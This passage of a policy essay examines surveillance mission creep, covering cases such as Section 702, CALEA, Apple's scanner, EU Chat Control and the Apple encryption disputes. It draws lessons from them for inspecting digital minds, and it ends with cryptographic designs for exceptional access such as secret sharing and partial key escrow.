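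An April 2023 opinion by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described improper FBI searches for a United States senator, a state senator and a state judge. The state judge had complained to the FBI about alleged civil rights violations by a police chief. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023) adds that the court saw progress in curbing broad searches made without suspicion.

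Here the violations came to light mainly through official oversight. Justice Department lawyers reviewed the FBI's searches, though they could check only some of them, and reported violations to the court. A disclosure law then required the government to publish the court's important opinions, with secret passages removed. But the public had to wait more than a year for the opinion by Contreras, which was dated 21 April 2022 and released on 19 May 2023, according to ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023).

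The court found violations but was less effective at punishing them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) complained that the court had imposed no restrictions beyond those the FBI proposed and had once again approved searches for Americans' messages.

Even so, those restrictions seem to have reduced searches for Americans. The FBI's search software used to include Section 702 data automatically, so an employee could search it without meaning to. In 2021 the bureau changed the default so that staff had to choose to include it. Officially reported searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the following year, and to about 5,500 by 2024. One hacking investigation accounted for well over half of the first figure. The lower total leaves reviewers far fewer searches to check, but it doesn't prove that the remaining ones were proper.

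Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026. Democrats had opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). That dispute appears to have done more to stop the renewal than the FBI's record. Collection continued because the court approves it for a year at a time, and McDaniel explains that companies must keep handing over material until the current approval runs out. A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency in Congress. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that in November supporters were trying to revive the law through the annual defence bill, before a new Democratic majority could reform it.

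### Secret files at Telecom Italia

In September 2006, Milan prosecutors had about 20 people arrested over a trade in secret files at Telecom Italia, Italy's largest telephone company. Those arrested included Giuliano Tavaroli, the company's former head of security, and Emanuele Cipriani, a private detective. The prosecutors accused the group of compiling files on thousands of people from phone records and confidential official data.

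In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that insiders had apparently enabled wiretaps on 6,000 people over ten years, including politicians, judges and journalists. They thought the insiders did it for money, possibly including blackmail. The figure of 6,000 may overstate the amount of wiretapping, because the criminal case centred on the files rather than on recorded calls, but insiders had still turned their access into a private business.

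Italian press reports described a company system that let staff look up customers' call records without leaving a trace. If the reports are right, an auditor could have read every log and found no sign of these lookups. Only a criminal investigation exposed the trade.

No single safeguard caught all three kinds of abuse. Audits worked at the NSA and the FBI when the systems recorded each search and someone outside the investigator's team read the records. The public then learned what the NSA already knew through leaks and a senator's letter. At Telecom Italia, the people responsible for security were among the suspects, and only an outside authority with the power to make arrests could deal with them.

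### From telephones to the internet

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 US law, requires telephone companies to be able to tap a suspect's calls. Congress exempted "information services", which then included email and internet access. It also allowed the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to extend the law to a new service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service, if doing so was in the public interest.

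In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the regulator to use that clause. The regulator agreed in 2005, reasoning that broadband had taken over part of the local telephone service's former role, since people once dialled in to the internet over a telephone line. The decision covered broadband providers and internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Universities and others challenged it, but a federal appeals court upheld it two to one in 2006.

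It is debatable whether this was mission creep. The purpose stayed the same, since police still needed legal authority for each wiretap, and switching from a telephone to an internet call doesn't weaken the grounds for suspecting someone. But the duty to build in access spread, without a new vote, to equipment that Congress had seemed to exempt.

Another limit in the same law, which has lasted much longer, is that a telephone company need not decrypt a customer's call unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. From 2010 the FBI sought a law extending wiretap duties to internet messaging services, but in 2015 the Obama administration decided not to ask Congress for one. The government needed new legislation to get round the decryption limit because Congress had stated it plainly, whereas the internet exemption, which lasted 11 years, depended partly on a regulator's judgement.

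### British councils and school places

In 2008 council officials in Poole, England, secretly watched Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children for about three weeks. The officials wrongly suspected the family of lying about its address to get a place at a popular school.

The officials relied on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. It let public bodies authorise covert surveillance to prevent or detect crime or prevent disorder, with no minimum level of seriousness, though many people thought of it as a law for terrorism and serious crime. Councils elsewhere used the act against litterers and people who didn't clean up after their dogs. In a 2010 report, the campaign group Big Brother Watch counted more than 8,000 council surveillance operations over two years. That total includes investigations many people would support, such as those into rogue traders, so it doesn't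 measure misuse.

The councils could do this without any amendment to the act, because Parliament had drafted the powers loosely and each council could approve its own operations. The Paton family could complain only because the council told them about the surveillance. In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about such surveillance, ruled that the council had acted unlawfully.

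From November 2012 councils needed a magistrate's approval. For covert surveillance of this kind, they also had to be investigating an offence with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, with exceptions for selling alcohol or tobacco to children. Councils could therefore no longer use it to investigate dog fouling or most littering. The change is good evidence that a country can narrow a power after officials misuse it, but it came 12 years after the act and followed a case so petty that hardly anyone would defend it.

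### Apple's scanner

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse on its customers' phones. It would have worked like this:

1. Child protection organisations turn known abuse images into hashes. These hashes are designed to stay the same when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture.
2. Apple puts a disguised list of the hashes on every phone.
3. Before a phone uploads a photograph to iCloud, it computes the photograph's hash and compares it with the list. It attaches the result in a form that neither the customer nor Apple can read.
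4. Once an account has about 30 matches, Apple can decrypt those results, and an employee looks at low-resolution copies of the pictures.
5. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it.

Apple would never have seen most customers' pictures, and the threshold of 30 was meant to prevent false accusations. The plan was narrower than the scanning other companies already did on their own servers, where they could examine every picture.

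Two months later Abelson, Anderson and twelve colleagues replied in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). Their main objection was that such a scanner works the same way whatever it is looking for. A hash of an abuse image and a hash of a banned political leaflet are both strings of digits. The list of hashes has to be secret, because publishing it would help criminals avoid detection, so the phone's owner can't tell what is on it. A government that wanted to find the leaflet would only need to have the leaflet's hash added. Searching text or speech too would require a software update, which phones already receive regularly. *Bugs in Our Pockets* concluded that policy, rather than technology, would keep the scanner to its original purpose.

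To address some of these concerns, Apple promised to refuse government requests to add other material. It would also use only hashes supplied by child protection organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions, so that no single government could secretly add one. These measures are real obstacles to secret additions but offer less protection against open ones, because a country could pass a law requiring Apple to search for something else, and Apple could no longer say it was unable to.

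It is much easier for a government to demand that Apple extend an existing scanner than build a new one, though it could demand either, since Apple can write new software for its phones at any time. When the FBI wanted help with a suspect's iPhone in 2016, Apple argued, among other things, that a court shouldn't force it to write software it had never made.

A British court has also put a child protection tool to another use. In 2004 BT, the British telecoms company, introduced a filter called Cleanfeed to block websites with images of child abuse. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The court acted openly and under existing copyright law. But the order was cheap for BT to carry out because the filter already existed, which is the process *Bugs in Our Pockets* describes.

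Apple paused its plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, the company made much the same argument as its critics, telling a child protection group that scanning for one kind of content could lead to broader surveillance.

### Chat Control in December 2026

The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 went further than Apple's, covering new abuse images and attempts to groom children as well as known pictures. It also included client-side scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The European Parliament rejected this, and after years of negotiation the member states did too.

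The member states' position of November 2025 dropped the explicit duty to scan. Ken Macon, a critic quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025), argued that the position would instead reward or penalise companies according to whether they scanned "voluntarily". A temporary law already allowed voluntary scanning. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that this law expired in 2026 and that member states adopted a new version in July. The new version runs until 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Reuter lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as companies that scan.

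The Commission and the member states want a permanent law that allows voluntary scanning by companies, including scans of people whom nobody suspects. Parliament instead wants compulsory searches, but a judge would have to approve them, and they would cover only particular suspects and known material. A sixth round of talks in late September produced no agreement on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

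Negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, but a proposal leaked on 1 December would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The proposal came from Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warned that the change could permit client-side scanning. Reuter thought it far from certain that the talks would finish on schedule.

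So far the European case supports the critics only in part. The stated purpose has remained child protection, and nobody in these talks has proposed scanning for pirated films or political material. The range of messages and people covered keeps changing, but the proposal has become much narrower since 2022, which doesn't fit a simple theory of ever-expanding surveillance.

### What kept some powers narrow

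Scandals are a biased sample, because newspapers report on a council that follows a family to school but not on the thousands of officials who use a power as Parliament intended. We can't use these cases to estimate how often mission creep happens, but they give some idea of what prevents it.

A clear limit in the text of a law helps keep officials from widening the purposes of their access. The decryption limit in CALEA and the six-month threshold for British councils were both hard to reinterpret. A list of crimes for which access is allowed is weaker protection, since a legislature can keep adding to it. American wiretap law began in 1968 with a limited list of offences, and Congress has extended that list many times.

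Requiring an outsider's agreement also helps. Councils stopped approving their own surveillance, and the FBI had to answer to a court, even if the court was lenient. In the EU, both the Parliament and the member states must approve a new law, and judges can later strike it down. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that Parliament was holding firm because a law allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and wouldn't survive in court.

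Expiry dates have been less effective than they might seem. Europe's voluntary scanning law lapsed but came back within months, and collection under Section 702 continued after the section lapsed. An expiry date does force a debate and give opponents leverage, but it ends a power only if enough politicians are willing to do without it.

Finally, many of the people affected could object. Apple's customers could buy another phone, and European voters could write to their representatives. This condition may be the hardest to reproduce for digital minds, which might have neither money nor votes. Their owners would have both, but would probably defend their own trade secrets more strongly than the minds' privacy.

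### Wages, gambling and drugs inside a computer

After giving their main reasons for inspection, Bostrom and Shulman mention other laws that might "reach inside computers" once most citizens and most economic and political activity are there. Their examples are minimum wage and worker safety laws, and prohibitions on gambling, prostitution and drugs. They listed these in the original case for inspection, before anyone had built a mechanism for it.

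Extending some of these laws to digital minds would be reasonable. If most workers were digital, a minimum wage that covered only humans would leave most workers unprotected. Few people call it mission creep when a labour inspector visits a new factory. The worry is how the government would enforce the law. A labour inspector looks at pay records and talks to workers, whereas an inspection hook might let an inspector examine the workers' minds directly.

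The government could use a hook for these extra purposes more easily if it already reveals some of the information they require. For example, if the minimum wage is $10 an hour, an employer could comply by paying a digital mind $80 for eight hours by the clock. But a mind running at ten times normal speed would work 80 hours in its own time and earn $1 for each. To enforce a minimum wage based on the mind's own time, an inspector would need to know its pay, hours and speed. An inspector enforcing a copy cap might already be monitoring speed, so the government would have to add only the pay records.

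Enforcing drug laws would require a hook that did more than count copies. Bostrom and Shulman don't describe a digital drug, but it might be a temporary change to a mind's own software that produces pleasure. A hook that read a mind's internal states to look for suffering could probably detect this, because an inspector who can recognise agony may also be able to recognise euphoria. The inspector would only need to change what the installed software searched for, as a government might add a hash to Apple's list.

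The most reliable restriction is therefore to build a hook that can't collect enough information to enforce the other laws. That would work for a cap on copies, provided the hook's owner couldn't later expand its access with an update. It wouldn't work for detecting abuse of digital minds, which requires deep access from the start, so the restrictions there would have to be legal.

The British threshold shows how hard it is to write limits on which offences inspectors can act on. If they could act only on offences that carry at least six months in prison, they could pursue many drug offences but not a British employer who broke the minimum wage law, because the penalty is a fine. A rule based on seriousness would thus let inspectors enforce a law against something a digital mind does to itself, but not one that protects it from its employer.

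A better rule would name the wrongs that justify looking inside, such as torture, kidnapping and killing, and bar prosecutors from using anything else an inspector saw. Adding a wrong to the list would require a legislative vote, so that a regulator couldn't stretch the law as happened with CALEA. Inspectors would need an outsider's approval to open a particular mind, and somebody else would have to read the logs. The minds should also be told afterwards that an inspector had looked, since otherwise they could never challenge the inspection, as the Paton family challenged the surveillance of them.

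These safeguards could still fail. Voters who disliked digital gambling could get the law changed to allow inspections for it, and the access needed would already exist. But they would have to change the law openly, which would give opponents a chance to stop them.

### Policing thought

People can think what they like partly because nobody can check their thoughts. The law also protects them, because it generally punishes only what people do, attempt or agree to do. A person who imagines a murder and never mentions it is safe from the police. Deep inspection would remove the practical protection from digital minds and leave only the legal one.

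Bostrom and Shulman accept that some monitoring of AIs' private thoughts may be necessary to prevent mind crime, in which an AI imagines conscious beings and abuses them inside its own mind. They think freedom of thought would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, and compare this to campaign finance laws that may restrict the free speech of billionaires.

An inspector would have to tell that apart from fiction, which might be extremely difficult. Searching for violent or cruel themes would be easier, but it would flag every digital novelist who wrote about a murder. Even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a million minds each imagine 1,000 scenes a day, and the detector wrongly flags one innocent scene in a million. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If it also found ten real crimes a day, about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false,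 and an inspector might have to read an innocent mind's thoughts to dismiss each one.

Dangerous AIs would add to the pressure for access. Bostrom and Shulman say that misaligned or criminal AIs may need close surveillance during parts of the transition to advanced AI. A government might reasonably want to know if a powerful system was planning an attack. But the same access would also let officials read the system's plans to organise a strike or vote against the government, and they would have to choose not to.

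A law could let inspectors use what they find only to rescue a victim or prevent a specific attack, and never to punish a mind for an opinion or a fantasy. Clear limits of this kind have lasted in CALEA. But this one would have less technical support than almost any limit on phone surveillance, because access that can find a victim hidden in a mind's imagination can find everything else there. People who think no government would respect such a limit for long have a reason to leave private thoughts uninspected, even though doing so would abandon any victims inside them.

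## Can courts and companies restrain secret access orders?

Legal limits on access do little unless somebody can enforce them. Apple fought the American government over access to its customers' data in open court in 2016, and has been fighting the British government, largely in secret, since 2025. The company could afford good lawyers and had a commercial reason to object. A digital mind might have no lawyer and might never learn that anyone had ordered access to it.

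### Apple against the FBI

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police that day. The FBI found Farook's work iPhone in a car and had a warrant to search it. The FBI already had his online backups, but the last one dated from 19 October, more than six weeks before the attack, according to *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc* (US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, 2016).

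A numeric passcode protected the phone. The FBI could not simply try every combination, because the phone imposed delays after wrong guesses and might permanently erase the key to its data after ten of them. On 16 February 2016 Judge Sheri Pym, without first hearing from Apple, signed the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. Apple had to supply software that would:

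- turn off the automatic erasure
- let the FBI send guesses from a computer instead of typing them by hand
- remove any delay that the phone's software added between guesses

At ten guesses a second, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 17 minutes and all one million six-digit passcodes in about 28 hours.

The order also limited the software to that phone by requiring Apple to tie it to the phone's unique identifier. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and let the FBI send passcode guesses remotely, so the software never had to leave Apple's custody.

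The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect dialled. Courts applying that decision consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden would be, and whether its help is necessary. The government argued that Apple's software blocked the search, that writing a program for one phone was a reasonable burden, and that nobody else could do it. It added that Apple had obeyed similar orders for older iPhones and now seemed to be protecting its marketing strategy.

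Apple (2016) replied that the All Writs Act only fills gaps in the law, and that there was no gap here because Congress had refused to give the government this power. It also argued that the order would impose an unprecedented burden and violate its constitutional rights, including freedom of speech. In an earlier filing, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), Apple wrote, "This is not a case about one isolated iPhone". The FBI's director, James Comey, had himself told Congress that the question went far beyond any one case and that the courts couldn't resolve it.

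The order's limits reasonably addressed the fear that the software would leak and be used to unlock other people's phones, but not the precedent the order would set. If Apple had lost, other judges could have ordered the same help for other phones, and the work would have been easier the second time.

No higher court settled the matter. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way in. A week later the FBI had the data, and Pym's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) cancelled her earlier order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot. In Brooklyn, Judge James Orenstein had refused a similar request in a drug case, but the government dropped its appeal after somebody supplied the passcode. The San Bernardino phone held only information about Farook's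 work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

### What the FBI had not tried

The government had told the court that neither it nor Apple knew any other way to get the data. Two years later, *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, 2018) concluded that this claim was accurate at the time, because the FBI couldn't yet open the phone. But it also found that the FBI had not looked hard enough for an alternative.

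The unit responsible for the phone had asked its partners only about tools they already had, not to check with outside companies. The head of another unit, which handled hacking for national security cases, learned at a meeting on 11 February that his colleagues were stuck. He knew of a company that had completed almost 90 per cent of a method for that model of phone and asked it to make the work a priority. The company had a possible solution by 16 March. The FBI later disputed that his request had made any difference, saying the company had developed the method on its own.

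When the outside company's method worked, the head of the first unit was annoyed that the case against Apple couldn't go ahead, and he asked his colleague why he had brought the company in. Amy Hess, the senior official who had admitted that the bureau's data on encryption was poor, thought of the phone as the "poster child" for the bureau's campaign. She feared that the unit head had kept quiet about a solution to win a court ruling. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing ability to unlock the phone.

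Neither Pym nor Apple could have discovered any of this in February 2016, because the FBI's dealings with such companies were confidential. A court hearing can't reliably test a claim that only one side can investigate. Anyone applying to inspect a computer that runs digital minds should therefore have to list the less intrusive methods they have tried, and an official with access to the applicant's files should check the list before the judge decides.

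### The British notice

British law lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice if a senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, approves it. Officials still need a separate warrant to read anyone's data. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received the notice.

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice in January requiring a general ability to read fully encrypted material, including that of users abroad. Later in February, Apple announced that it would withdraw Advanced Data Protection from the United Kingdom. This setting keeps backup keys on users' devices. New UK users can no longer turn it on. Existing users will have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline by 19 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

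By withdrawing the setting, Apple avoided building a way into accounts that used it, but it also gave the British government much of what it apparently wanted in Britain. Apple holds the keys to ordinary British backups and can decrypt them when it receives a warrant, so British customers lost protection even though Apple was resisting the notice. Martin thinks Apple effectively complied with the notice by removing the setting.

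The American government objected on behalf of its own citizens. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote that forcing Apple to create a backdoor to Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that ministers had issued another notice. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes this notice as covering only "British users", but nobody outside the case knows whether that means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. Two senior British officials told the Financial Times that the Americans were no longer pressing for withdrawal.

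### Getting the case into the open

Apple challenged the original notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Home Office wanted the first hearing held without a public listing. The judges refused and gave their reasons in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), where they described this as "a truly extraordinary step". The BBC and other media organisations, campaign groups and five members of the US Congress had asked for openness. On 7 April 2025 the tribunal published the names of the parties and the general nature of the case.

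That October, shortly after the reports of a new notice, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change of circumstances". Apple had to start again in July 2026. In both countries, a change in the facts let the government avoid, or at least postpone, a ruling on its powers. But a separate claim brought by Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals in March 2025 survived. It challenged the whole system of notices, so it did not depend on any one notice remaining in force.

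The UK's Information Commissioner's Office allowed more secrecy, ruling in February 2026 that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held information about the reported notice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

The tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that Apple had received a notice. The Home Secretary had argued that confirmation would damage national security and that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny any notice. The judges did not believe that the government had kept to this policy. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their finding that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers. The government had also let Apple brief senior American officials. It said that leak inquiries had identified no source, but gave the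 tribunal no details of those inquiries.

Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the government had produced no assessment showing that the tribunal's disclosures in 2025 had done any harm. The government's refusal to confirm the notice was also hard to reconcile with the openness that two GCHQ officials had recommended in 2018.

The 2026 ruling against the government was a limited victory. In 2025 the tribunal had said that it must accept the Home Secretary's view of a national security risk unless that view was irrational or legally flawed. The government lost largely because its own people had talked to journalists and Apple had talked to the Americans. If they had all kept quiet, the judges would have had much less reason to doubt the claimed risk. The judges also agreed that publishing everything about the notice would be harmful,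 so its contents remain secret for now.

### What the tribunal still has to decide

Nobody has yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, at least two years after Apple received the original notice. Apple challenges the notice on five grounds. The tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public, namely whether the power covers interception outside the United Kingdom and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security that companies offer their customers. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim requires.

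The government replies that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals must not be beyond the reach of the law. A spokesperson told Martin that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". That is true of accounts for which Apple holds the keys. For accounts with Advanced Data Protection, the notice would demand more, because Apple would have to regain an ability it had given up.

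The spokesperson also said that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is the government's best argument, because nobody elected Apple and its interests are partly commercial. But voters can't hold ministers responsible for an order they haven't heard of. Liberty's *Why we’re challenging the UK Government’s attempts to break encryption* argues that the system lacks sufficient safeguards and transparency, may weaken security for millions of people, and may already have been used to issue similar orders to other companies. WhatsApp asked to join the case, but the tribunal refused.

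### Australia's assistance law

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 gives the government three ways to seek a company's help. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a company to use an ability it already has, and a technical capability notice compels it to build a new one. None may require a "systemic weakness" in encryption, which roughly means a weakness that affects a whole class of technology rather than a particular target.

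A company that receives a capability notice can demand an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge. Revealing a notice is punishable by up to five years in prison, but companies may publish the total number they have received over a period of at least six months. Allowing these totals is a modest but useful concession, given that the British tribunal spent nearly two years considering whether anybody could confirm one notice.

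The government's annual reports record seven police requests for voluntary help up to June 2019 and 11 in the following year, with no compulsory notices in either period. These figures leave out the domestic intelligence agency, whose numbers are secret. Police may not have needed the compulsory powers, or companies may have agreed to requests because they knew a notice might follow.

### Who would speak for the minds inside?

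In the San Bernardino case, only the phone's manufacturer, Apple, resisted, and few others were in a position to object. The county health department owned the phone and consented to the search. Farook, the employee who had used it, was dead, and he had signed a policy letting his employer search it.

The owner of a mind host might be the suspect, and inspectors couldn't warn someone they suspected of torturing digital minds, because he could delete or move his victims. An innocent owner might not defend the minds either. A company that rents out computers might lose little by agreeing to an inspection that exposed its customers' minds but none of its own secrets. The owner's consent shouldn't count as the mind's. Even if a mind had "accepted" inspection in its terms of employment, as Farook did for his phone, its owner might have engineered that consent.

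The firm that built the computer might resist an access order for commercial reasons, as Apple did. But Apple's customers are the people whose photographs are at stake, whereas this firm's customer would be the computer's owner, not the mind running on it. The firm's legal resistance would therefore help a mind that shared its owner's wish to keep inspectors out, but not one that needed rescuing from its owner.

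To sue for itself, a digital mind would first need standing, the right to bring a case. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled 5–2 that an elephant named Happy could not use habeas corpus, a procedure for contesting unlawful detention, to challenge her confinement in the Bronx Zoo. The court reasoned that habeas corpus protects human beings. Unless legislatures changed the law, a court could apply the same reasoning to software.

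Even people whose legal personhood is undisputed can fail in court if the surveillance is secret. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups, by five votes to four, because they couldn't show that the government was about to collect their messages. Privacy International and Liberty got further with their challenges in Britain. A law on mind hosts could give recognised organisations a similar right to challenge inspection orders on behalf of the minds affected, without proving that inspectors had looked at any particular mind.

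Telling a mind about an order is also harder than telling a person. If the owner can read the mind's memory, he can read any warning it receives. If he can edit its memory, he can make it forget a notice delivered after the inspection. It would be safer to notify an advocate outside the computer, who would keep a record and tell the mind once it was safe. Lawmakers would also need to decide whether telling one instance is enough when a thousand are running.

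The British tribunal offers a partial model for such an advocate. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) divided its September hearing into three parts. Everyone attended the public part, the campaign groups had to leave for the second, and Apple also had to leave for the third. Jason Beer, a barrister appointed to assist the tribunal, stayed throughout and made arguments that supported whoever was absent. An advocate for digital minds could do this without the minds or their suspected owner knowing about the hearing. But Apple and the campaign groups had already explained what they wanted. An advocate for minds that didn't know about the case would have to guess their objections, and might guess badly if the minds were very unlike ours.

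Delay would also matter more, because a mind running at ten times normal speed would have lived through at least 20 years between January 2025 and the British hearing. A court that took that long would need the power to suspend an inspection order while it considered the case, or to temporarily limit what inspectors could see.

A foreign government might help some digital minds, particularly those its own citizens or companies owned. The British case suggests that an inspecting government could satisfy the foreign one by exempting those minds and inspecting the rest. Minds without a nationality would have no foreign government to protect them. Publicity would also be a less reliable restraint. Millions of iPhone users could see that a setting had disappeared, but people outside a data centre might notice nothing if it were secretly inspected.

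The encryption disputes also leave out a problem that would be common on mind hosts, where two minds on the same computer could want opposite things. Farook's phone had no interests of its own, but one mind might be a prisoner who wants an inspection while another wants to keep its thoughts private. A single advocate couldn't represent both properly. The prisoner would need a lawyer who could ask the tribunal to order an inspection, and the other mind would need a different lawyer to argue for limits on it.

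## Can access be designed so that it is hard to abuse?

A court's power to reject access orders doesn't stop a corrupt official or a thief who already has a working key. Some cryptographers have therefore tried to design access that resists misuse even when people break the rules. Most of their proposals rely on one of four safeguards: several trustees must agree, each use costs a lot, investigators must physically hold the device, or investigators must publish a record before access works.

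How well these designs work could affect what governments may legally demand. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia couldn't make messaging companies keep the ability to decrypt messages, largely because this would weaken security for every user. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) cites a commentator who thinks the ruling leaves room for a method that doesn't weaken everyone's security.

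### Any two of three trustees

The Clipper chip's two half-keys were useless separately, so losing either one would have locked out the police. A threshold scheme avoids this problem by letting any *k* of *n* trustees rebuild the key, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. The usual method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three trustees should be able to recover it. A computer treats the key as the starting height of a straight line and picks a random slope, say 5. Trustee 1's share is based on the line's height after one step, trustee 2's on its height after two steps and trustee 3's on its height after three. The computer divides each height by 11 and keeps only the remainder, so every share is between 0 and 10.

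| Trustee | Height of the line | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 0 |

Two points determine a straight line, so any two trustees can find the key. Trustees 1 and 2 see the line rise by 5 in one step, from 1 to 6. Going back one step from 1 gives −4, and adding 11 gives 7, which is the key. Trustees 2 and 3 see a change of −6, which becomes 5 when they add 11. Going back two steps from 6 also gives −4, and adding 11 again gives 7. Trustees 1 and 3 get the same answer.

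Trustee 1 knows only that the height after one step is 1. The key could be 0 with a slope of 1, or 10 with a slope of 2. Each of the 11 possible keys has one slope that fits, so all of them remain equally likely. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers. To require three trustees, the computer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

An access scheme that needs any five of nine trustees to cooperate stays secure if four are corrupt, and still works if four are ill or refuse to help. *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research* (Varia, 2018) describes proposals that divide the power of access between government agencies, between a government and a company, or between several governments.

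The mathematics doesn't ensure that the trustees have a good reason to agree. Varia warns that technology companies have had trouble checking whether requests really come from the police and have a court's approval. If all nine trustees rely on the same police identity system, someone with one stolen login might deceive them all. Rebuilding a key also creates a complete copy that somebody could keep and reuse. It is safer for each trustee to perform part of the decryption, so that nobody ever holds the whole key.

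*SELDOM* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) presents a prototype of this safer kind, based on Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through a series of volunteers' computers. The prototype stores an encrypted record of who made each connection. If the police want a name, a consortium votes on the request and jointly decrypts that one record. The police learn who the user is, but the system doesn't decrypt what the user sent. The paper estimates that a network the size of Tor would need at most 636 terabytes to store two years of encrypted identities, which is affordable. But almost all of those records would concern people whom nobody suspects, and a corrupt consortium could identify any of those people.

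### Making each access expensive

Trustees who are careless or afraid can approve a million requests almost as easily as one. Some designs therefore make each access expensive, in the hope that a government will pay to read one suspect's data but not a whole population's.

Partial key escrow gives the authorities some of a key's bits and leaves them to find the rest by trial and error. With a 128-bit key, an escrow agent might hold 88 bits. Police with those bits would have to search only 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion, while someone without them would have to search 2¹²⁸. From 1996 the international version of Lotus Notes, a commercial office program that Ray Ozzie had created, used a similar scheme. Its keys were 64 bits long, and it encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could read them, which left the agency 40 bits to find.

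How well this protects people depends on the price of computing. The table shows how long it takes to try every possible value of 40 unknown bits. On average, a searcher would find the right value in half that time.

| Equipment | Keys tried per second | One target | A million targets, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 computers in the 1990s | 12.8 million | 24 hours | 2,700 years |
| 37 rented cloud machines in 2026 | 108 million | 2.8 hours | 320 years |
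| One RTX 3070 graphics card | 3.87 billion | 4.7 minutes | 9 years |

The 1990s speed comes from Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. The other two speeds come from *Renting the Cracking Machine with a Cost-and-Time Analysis* (2026) and are for DES. Other ciphers would be faster or slower to search.

In the 1990s, the computing needed to find each key limited mass searches fairly well. Police could wait a day for a murder suspect's key, but finding a million keys within a year would have taken more than a million computers. With 1,000 gaming graphics cards, finding a million keys would take just over three days. If each card costs 20 cents an hour to rent, finding one key costs less than two cents, and finding a million costs about $16,000.

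The graphics card is about 300 times as fast as the 400 old computers, so leaving eight more bits of each key unknown would roughly restore the original delay. But this protects only new messages, because anyone who recorded old ones can still use the faster card to search for their keys.

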